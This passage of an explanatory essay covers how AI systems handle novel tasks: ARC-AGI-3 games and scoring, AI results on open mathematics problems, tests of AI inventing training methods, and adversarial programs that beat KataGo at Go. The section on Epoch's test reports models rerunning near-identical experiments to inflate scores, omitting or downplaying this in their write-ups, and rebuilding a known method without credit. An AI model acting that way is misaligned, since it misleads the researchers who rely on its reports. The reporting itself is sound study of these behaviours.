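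ARC Prize finds the first condition strange because it thinks human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. That probably overstates the difference. Anyone who has done a sudoku has an advantage on puzzle 4cd1b7b2, and people took more than ten times as long to finish Dubey and colleagues' platform game when its familiar cues were disguised. Still, an adult who has never seen an ARC-AGI puzzle can usually solve one, and in 2024 most language models could not.

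### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

One of the public games, cd82, has a container, some paint and a small target picture in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover that the container's position determines which side gets painted, and that the goal is to reproduce the target picture. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels.

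Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on the same game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded games, reports that the model had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and that it detected the painting two moves later. It never combined the two facts into a plan for copying the target.

ARC Prize took several precautions against the kind of practice that had weakened the earlier tests. It published only 25 of the games, and the 110 secret ones are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. No game contains letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys. Designers also checked whether games were too similar by writing programs to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

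This check addresses a problem from the controlled experiments, where the number of tasks was misleading because thousands of them could have the same solution. It can't remove every similarity, since all 135 games use the same screen, similar controls and an easy first level that introduces the rules. A player can reasonably begin any of them by trying each key, noting what changes, guessing the goal and then planning a route.

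### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many moves a player needs to finish a level on first seeing the game. ARC Prize calls this action efficiency. The basic score for a level is

level score = (human baseline ÷ moves the system used)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, the scores are:

| Moves the system used | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
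| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. The case in the last row illustrates the formula but can't occur in the official tests, because ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human number of moves. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15, so a system that matches the baseline on four levels and fails the fifth gets 67%.

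Action efficiency counts only the moves a model makes in a game. Hours of reasoning between moves don't lower the score, and neither does training. The metric therefore measures efficiency in use, or how few moves a trained system needs to learn a game. It leaves out the knowledge and practice the system already has when it starts, which make up most of what Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by.

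The human baseline comes from more than 450 members of the public tested at a center in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. ARC Prize first based it on the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player among those who finished the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best players. The same revision let a system earn up to 115% on a level, to offset a weaker result elsewhere in the game. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they can't explain the much larger gains that followed.

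ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of roughly ten testers solved each one. People finished 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. Since the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, it represents a fairly successful player. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

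When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Recorded games from that spring show that broad knowledge sometimes made models play worse. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves using the false theory that clicking teleported its character. It applied the same theory to the second level and never recovered.

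Scores rose quickly from July:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those settings, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person, so that action efficiency would still separate the two.

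Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What the two harnesses preserve

A language model keeps no information between requests, so the harness must send back anything from earlier requests that the model needs. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer.

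| Information from earlier moves | Standard harness | Provider Adapter with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the model's visible replies | Kept | Kept |
| The model's private reasoning | Discarded after each move | Kept |
| The oldest material, when the record gets too long | Dropped | Summarized by the model |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, explaining that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move because it could see what it had done but not why. Enabling two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning and one that summarized old material, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth of the previous amount.

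ARC Prize wanted a test in which no company benefited from special software, and its designers believed that a future AGI should manage with the basic interface. An experiment before the launch gave it good reason to distrust custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but the model still scored 0% on a different one.

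Chollet didn't object to OpenAI's settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses containing knowledge about the test, but accepted general features that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, and asked them to report the settings and cost clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

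Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that these scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement in under two months. The settings that produced 38.3% would be a closer match for Astra's 99.9%, but OpenAI measured that score on the public games, which are easier.

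### Three explanations for Astra's result

Astra had never seen the secret games, so it must have worked out their particular rules while playing. It could have done so because it remembered more during play, because it had practiced on similar games, or because broad training had made it better at learning in general. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

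#### Better memory

Memory clearly affected Astra's score. With its private reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning turned off, compared with only 62.7% using the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting.

But memory can't explain the whole improvement, because Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same standard harness. Astra also did better when both models could keep their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra solved nearly all of the harder ones.

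Part of Astra's advantage with the standard harness may have come from taking better notes. In one game about rotating and extending mechanical arms, it invented a shorthand for recording each arm's length, the location of the controls and the order of its planned moves. Good notes also help a person with a poor memory, but the person has to understand the game well enough to know what to write down.

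The score of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or that it played some games at a human level and failed others. According to ARC Prize, recent models usually play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand how it works, which fits the second explanation better. In that case, losing track of the game would make a model fail some levels entirely, and preserving its reasoning would fix many of those failures at once.

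#### Practice on similar games

Chollet had told Fast Company that he expected developers to target ARC-AGI-3 as they had targeted the earlier versions, but that this would be harder and more expensive. In a second article from the interview, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he distinguished solving the games "the right way" from solving them by "training on millions of games".

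Developers had the means to do this. They could study 25 public games, and a game is well suited to reinforcement learning because the program can detect when the player has won. OpenAI also had a strong incentive, since it featured the ARC-AGI-3 score prominently when it launched Astra.

OpenAI has disclosed very little that would settle the question. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional work. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether Astra had practiced on games like the ones in the test. In a footnote, it wrote that its harness changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but the harness is the software around the model, so this does not rule out targeted training.

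Results from other models are consistent with targeted practice but don't prove it. In ARC Prize's list of scores, *Results*, two models released in the autumn scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, with Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet scored 72.44%. Skill at the colored grids evidently doesn't carry over to the games by itself. Anthropic may have trained its model on similar games or more heavily on other kinds of long tasks. *Results* doesn't identify the harness, so Sonnet may also have benefited from a better one.

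The precautions against similarity make simple memorization unlikely. But a developer could still generate an enormous variety of small grid games, and a model trained on them would learn what game designers tend to do, such as making the first level easy, adding a rule in each later level, and using an isolated picture in a corner as a target. Learning these patterns would save many moves, so even Astra's advantage over the median human could come from this kind of training.

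#### Better learning from broad training

The strongest evidence for a more general ability is how Astra dealt with rules as they appeared. ARC Prize tested it in a third harness, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. When it met enemies, it added a program for combat, and later one for guards that moved along patrol routes. It used another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

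The models that failed in the spring instead held on to a wrong theory or kept switching between theories without testing them. Checking predictions against the evidence and modeling a system in code are useful well beyond grid games. Developers train models heavily on programming, which rewards these habits, so Astra might have learned them without practicing on any similar games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open entry in the 2026 ARC Prize competition. Its agents use a freely available Chinese model, compressed to run without internet access on limited hardware. An agent tries a few moves, tests its theories about the rules, and writes confirmed rules and rejected theories to files it can read later. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games. The best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

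Frieder's result shows that a system can learn a game during play with its weights fixed, even when its underlying model isn't the strongest available. It also shows how much people can contribute, since Frieder designed the procedure for this test and one of the two submissions selected for final scoring used weights further trained by reinforcement learning. By ARC Prize's standards, this is specialized preparation, though most of it is a method for investigating games.

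All three explanations are probably partly right. Memory accounts for much of the difference between Astra's two scores, and a better model accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that rise came from practice on similar games and how much from a broader ability to learn. A better test would use problems with different screens, controls and kinds of goals, and would be run before any developer had seen an example.

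### Results since September

By late November, five models besides Astra had scored above 96% on ARC Prize's list, including models from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

Results with the standard harness improved more slowly. ARC Prize announced its competition results on December 4, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both kinds of score for two of these models:

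| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%. No model has yet met ARC Prize's condition for a future AGI, which is to solve the games with only the basic interface and its own notes.

Systems that outsiders can inspect have also scored highly on the older test. In the same competition, four teams scored above 85% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier. Competitors must publish their methods and their systems must run offline, so this progress doesn't depend on what a large company keeps secret.

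### Whether the result is AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's performance "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call it AGI. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, always respond to a move in the same way, and have fixed goals, while most problems outside games have none of these properties.

Chollet had made a similar argument in March, before any model did well. He thought the games required the ingredients of human intelligence "but on a very small scale". A player learns for five or ten minutes in a world with a few simple rules, while a person keeps learning for decades in a far more complicated one. He said that even a nearly perfect score would not mean human-level ability.

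The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, was impressed by Astra's ability to build a model of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considered its robustness the key question and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Like ARC Prize, he thought such systems would do best where answers can be checked. He also disputed claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was AGI, and complained that OpenAI had revealed too little about how Astra works for anyone to predict where it would fail.

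The low scores on freelance projects and expert work partly support this caution. A model that learns a new grid game faster than most people may still produce an architectural plan that no client would accept. But the objection that ARC-AGI-3 is too small would have applied equally when models scored below 1%, and many people then took those scores as evidence that language models couldn't adapt to anything new.

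In December 2024, Chollet proposed a different way to recognize AGI. It will have arrived, he wrote, when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By this standard, the time each test lasts matters more than any single score:

| Test | Released | A system scored above 85% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By June 2026 | At most 15 months |
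| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Under 6 months |

The dates don't show whether models are learning more efficiently or developers are extending coverage faster, because either would shorten the time a new kind of task stays out of reach. The dates also apply only to tasks that somebody has specified, illustrated with public examples and made easy to score, which is what developers need to prepare for them.

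A user in the forum thread that quoted Chollet predicted that models would score highly on ARC-AGI-3, enthusiasts would announce that AGI was near, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test, and he would release ARC-AGI-4. The prediction was mostly right, although ARC Prize has praised Astra and has not accused OpenAI of gaming the test. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas.

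## Open problems in mathematics and AI research

The secret ARC-AGI games were new to the models that played them, but the games' designers knew how to win. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so no developer can put it in the training data. Block's machine, which only looks up stored replies, would solve none of these problems. A trained model's data can at most include the methods that mathematicians used on other problems.

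In autumn 2026, AI systems produced results on hundreds of open problems, including one of the most famous in mathematics. But tests published that summer and autumn found that AI systems did badly when asked to invent something in AI itself. Comparing these cases helps show what kinds of new work a broadly trained system can do.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. They apply Newton's law of motion to each small parcel of fluid:

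acceleration = push from pressure differences + internal friction + any outside force

One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth. The alternative is "blow-up", in which the speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time.

This is hard to rule out because of how the equations scale. If a flow obeys them without an outside force, so does a copy that is half the size and moves at double the speed, so that everything happens in a quarter of the time. The copy has an eighth of the volume and four times the squared speed, so it contains half the energy.

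Suppose an eddy could turn into such a copy of itself in one second, and each copy could do the same in a quarter of the time the previous step took. The steps would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 seconds in total. By then the speed would have doubled infinitely many times without any extra energy. Conservation of energy therefore can't exclude blow-up, but the calculation doesn't show that any flow behaves like this.

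In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* gave an AI-generated proof that blow-up can happen, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* reports that the effort used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work.

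Mathematicians already had the equations, the energy argument and the shrinking rule, but no published proof that some flow blows up. It is less clear whether OpenAI's system found the central method by itself. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that the result was controversial. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. The case therefore shows that AI can produce an answer that was in nobody's training data, but it is weaker evidence that AI can come up with the decisive idea.

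### Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems

Readers can't infer a model's success rate from one famous result, because a company can leave its failures unpublished. OpenAI gave enough information to estimate a rate in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group represents one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems.

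The rate of complete solutions is lower, since the 372 results include partial progress, but 9% is still high for problems that specialists had left unsolved. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If failed attempts used the same amount, the whole list took 12,000 hours of thinking, or about 32 hours for each problem with a result.

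Some open problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls that when AI solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős earlier in the year, people explained the results away by saying that perhaps no human had attempted those problems and the literature already contained a similar solution. That explanation can't apply to a question as heavily studied as Navier–Stokes, but it may apply to part of a list of 4,000 problems.

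A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

In the earlier formula for failures on unfamiliar tasks, s is the fraction of new kinds of task that a system can handle anyway. Every problem on OpenAI's list was new in the sense that no solution was known, so s was at most about 9%. It would be zero for Block's table.

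### Record curves from a technique of 2006

The new work on elliptic curves is easier to separate from the old. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for its rational points, solutions where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, the curve y² = x³ + 17 passes through (-2, 3) and (2, 5). A straight line through those two points meets the curve again at another rational point, (1/4, 33/8).

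Repeating such constructions from these two starting points produces all the others. This curve has rank 2 because it needs two independent starting points. High ranks are extremely rare. The mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and no one found one of rank at least 29 until 2024.

In August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. In *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff describes their prompt as relatively simple, though Alpöge and Howell both know the field well. Others have since found three curves of rank at least 32.

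Epoch AI had included the search for a rank-30 curve in its collection of open problems for AI, and hoped in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* that any AI solution would come from "a useful new idea". But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds high-ranking curves by slicing a particular surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI "a real participant in the search", but pointed out that a person had constructed the essential geometric object two decades earlier.

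For years Elkies's surface was the only useful one, but Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several others that work about as well since August. Li estimates that he and others have searched roughly 10^19 curves, or about 3 × 10^18 for each curve of rank 32 or more that they found.

This search leaves open the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering it will take a "genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected new records every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. The records didn't come, and Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has such a method.

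### A test of inventing a training method

Epoch AI designed a test to find out whether models could make an invention in machine learning comparable to a recent human one. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it worked:

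1. Epoch chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the SDPO paper.
2. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for training, and cut off its internet access.
3. Each model had to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. It had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.
4. Epoch compared the improvement with SDPO's.

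The comparison works like this:

share of the human gain = (model's score - existing method's score) ÷ (SDPO's score - existing method's score)

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 51.5. A more generous comparison puts the share at 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the 15% figure compares methods that ran for similar times. The gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

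Both models also made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments. Scores in machine learning vary randomly from run to run. If they typically vary by about one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

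Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their scores don't reliably measure invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the human researchers' published result.

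Even with SDPO in their training data or input, the models couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had, so thinking of the idea wasn't their only difficulty.

### Two research questions without a score

Epoch's models had a number to improve, but in much of research, people have to decide for themselves which experiment would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data.

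Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs and web access. The original authors then graded the two resulting papers as if reviewing for a conference and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

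The agents also had reasonable ideas, since both reviewers noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ones. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called "a huge leap".

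Over fifteen rounds of review, a second copy of the model never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

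### Why mathematics went better

One possible explanation is that mathematics offers verifiable feedback, which ARC Prize lists as a condition for automating a task. The cases differ a lot in how someone can check an answer:

| Task | How someone checks an answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find curves of high rank | Exactly and automatically | Ranks of at least 30, 31 and 32 |
| Decide whether ranks have a limit | Exactly, once somebody has a proof | Still open |
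| Solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Exactly, in Lean | Solved |
| Invent a training method | By a score that varies randomly | At most 15% of the human gain |
| Answer a question for a research paper | By expert judgment | Both papers rejected |

The pattern mostly fits. A wrong proof stays wrong however often a model submits it, whereas Epoch's models could improve their scores by luck. But the second row shows that exact checking isn't enough. A computer could check a proof about the limit of ranks as easily as any other, but that doesn't help anyone find one. Automatic checking also wasn't available for every result. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Such checks may matter more during training, when developers can use them to decide which reasoning to reinforce.

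Cheap repeated attempts are a second explanation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^n

Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. A hundred attempts then give a 10% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give 95%, provided there is a way to recognize a good answer. This method suits searches for curves well, but testing a training technique takes much more compute. If one serious experiment took 30 GPU-hours, Epoch's 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for only 100.

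However, repetition can't explain most of the October results, which came from a single agent and a single prompt, though an agent can still try and discard many approaches in three hours. It doesn't explain the rejected papers either, because those agents stopped when they could still have run more experiments. They lacked the skill to tell whether a failure called for another attempt or a different approach.

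The third explanation is that current systems can recombine known methods but can't create new concepts. The best evidence is the elliptic curve search, which went furthest where a technique already existed and has made no visible progress where one seems to be missing. Machine-learning experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect also suggest this. None of the agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled published ones.

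But recombination varies widely in difficulty. The robot that had practiced 16 combinations of object, container and button could do the other 48, and nobody would call that invention. Combining known techniques to settle a question that has defeated specialists for decades is much harder, and mathematicians build careers on it. A shortage of new concepts also explains little about the failures in AI research. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues proposed ideas like those in the original papers, and Epoch's newer models already had knowledge of SDPO, but they failed to turn an idea into a convincing result.

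Another weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI's mathematical results and Anthropic's August elliptic curves came from internal models, whereas Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested publicly available ones. Differences in model strength may explain some of the gap in results, and nobody has published a test of OpenAI's mathematics model on Epoch's task.

### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

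In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could automate the research needed to give them that ability. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Models were now connecting ideas to make discoveries in mathematics. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields weren't doing this.

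The argument has three main steps. First, AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems by combining great persistence with knowledge of many neighboring fields. Second, this ability is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and solving a list of conjectures only partly achieves that. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes a model better, and AI research has advanced for over a decade without much new theory. Third, better learning methods tend to improve models at many tasks, so progress in one narrow field would spread to others.

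Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified its main component, a way of passing information between distant parts of a text. If the most important design in modern AI was largely a new combination of existing parts, a system that only recombines could still transform the field.

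This example looks easier in hindsight than it was. Researchers in 2015 had thousands of components to combine, and most combinations would have been useless. A mathematician can often reject a bad idea with a short argument, but an AI researcher may have to pay for a training run to rule one out.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord writes that "there is currently very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This is a good reply for problems that somebody has already stated, but it doesn't help with the two conference papers, where the agents had a question and still had to work out what would count as an answer.

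Cindy Wu, responding to Patel online, made a similar objection about AI research. Before a system can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what they want and that the system can't cheat. Wu thinks this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that suitable measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. ARC-AGI-3 measures roughly the second, and its history supports both Wu and Patel, since outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from practice on similar games.

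Patel also replies that much of the work in AI research is less mysterious than Wu suggests. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training data and network designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data improved pre-training more than better designs did, and that most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples. This work requires no expertise outside machine learning, so AI could plausibly do it. Beren Millidge drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar finding because he was considering the labor needed to cover every human skill.

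Epoch's test result is harder for Patel to explain. The test had a clear score, a strong starting point and a well-defined goal, and Patel expects AI to do well under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from one human paper, and models that knew the paper's method still fell short. Patel can point to AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. Owen and Bye also expect fast progress and plan to repeat the test with other inventions. They will need models that weren't trained on the papers describing those inventions, and the newest models have already been trained on the first paper.

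## Go programs beaten by unfamiliar strategies

Unlike an open mathematical problem, an opponent in a game can look for the situation that a system handles worst and create it again in the next game. The best Go programs play far better than any person and have practiced on tens of millions of games. Even so, in 2022 researchers trained a program that played at a beginner's level but won almost every game against the strongest Go program available.

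### How KataGo practices

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learns only by playing against itself. One cycle of its training works like this:

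1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore likely continuations. The more positions it examines, the better KataGo usually plays.
3. KataGo chooses both players' moves in this way until the game ends.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

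After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. Volunteers have continued the training since 2020. By July 2026, according to KataGo's website, their computers had played about 95 million training games, producing 4.7 billion rows of data.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so KataGo has trained on almost none of them. This usually does no harm, because strong players reach only a tiny fraction of them and self-play produces many positions similar to those. KataGo gets much less practice with positions that strong players avoid.

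Self-play can also hide a mistake. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. Its opponent is a copy with the same error, so the copy seldom attacks the group, the group survives, and the result seems to confirm the rating. Real training stops far short of the unexploitable strategy that an idealized form of self-play would reach in theory.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

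Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program much as KataGo was trained, except that the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

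The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first played early versions of KataGo with no search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a later version or let KataGo search more.

The attacker first exploited a weakness in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker reached positions in which KataGo passed although it was behind under the scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

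They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. These are its results against KataGo without the added rule:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

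### The loop

The second attacker won by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that formed a closed loop. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game:

1. The attacker opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 90%.
2. At move 20, the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, meaning that KataGo can capture it whenever it needs to.
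3. KataGo's stones surround the small group and join up into a loop.
4. From move 74, the attacker uses its "dead" stones and new ones outside to surround the loop. This takes more than 100 moves.
5. KataGo could still save the loop with one simple move, but plays elsewhere. At move 189 the attacker closes the last way out, and nothing KataGo does afterward can save the stones.

A person who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. In most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the loop, often until one move before.

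KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone and can't detect when the information has gone all the way around a loop. It would then count the same liberties several times, so a loop with three liberties might look as safe as a group with six or nine. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. In one position, they changed the color of a single stone. This broke the loop but didn't change the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

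### A beginner that beats a champion

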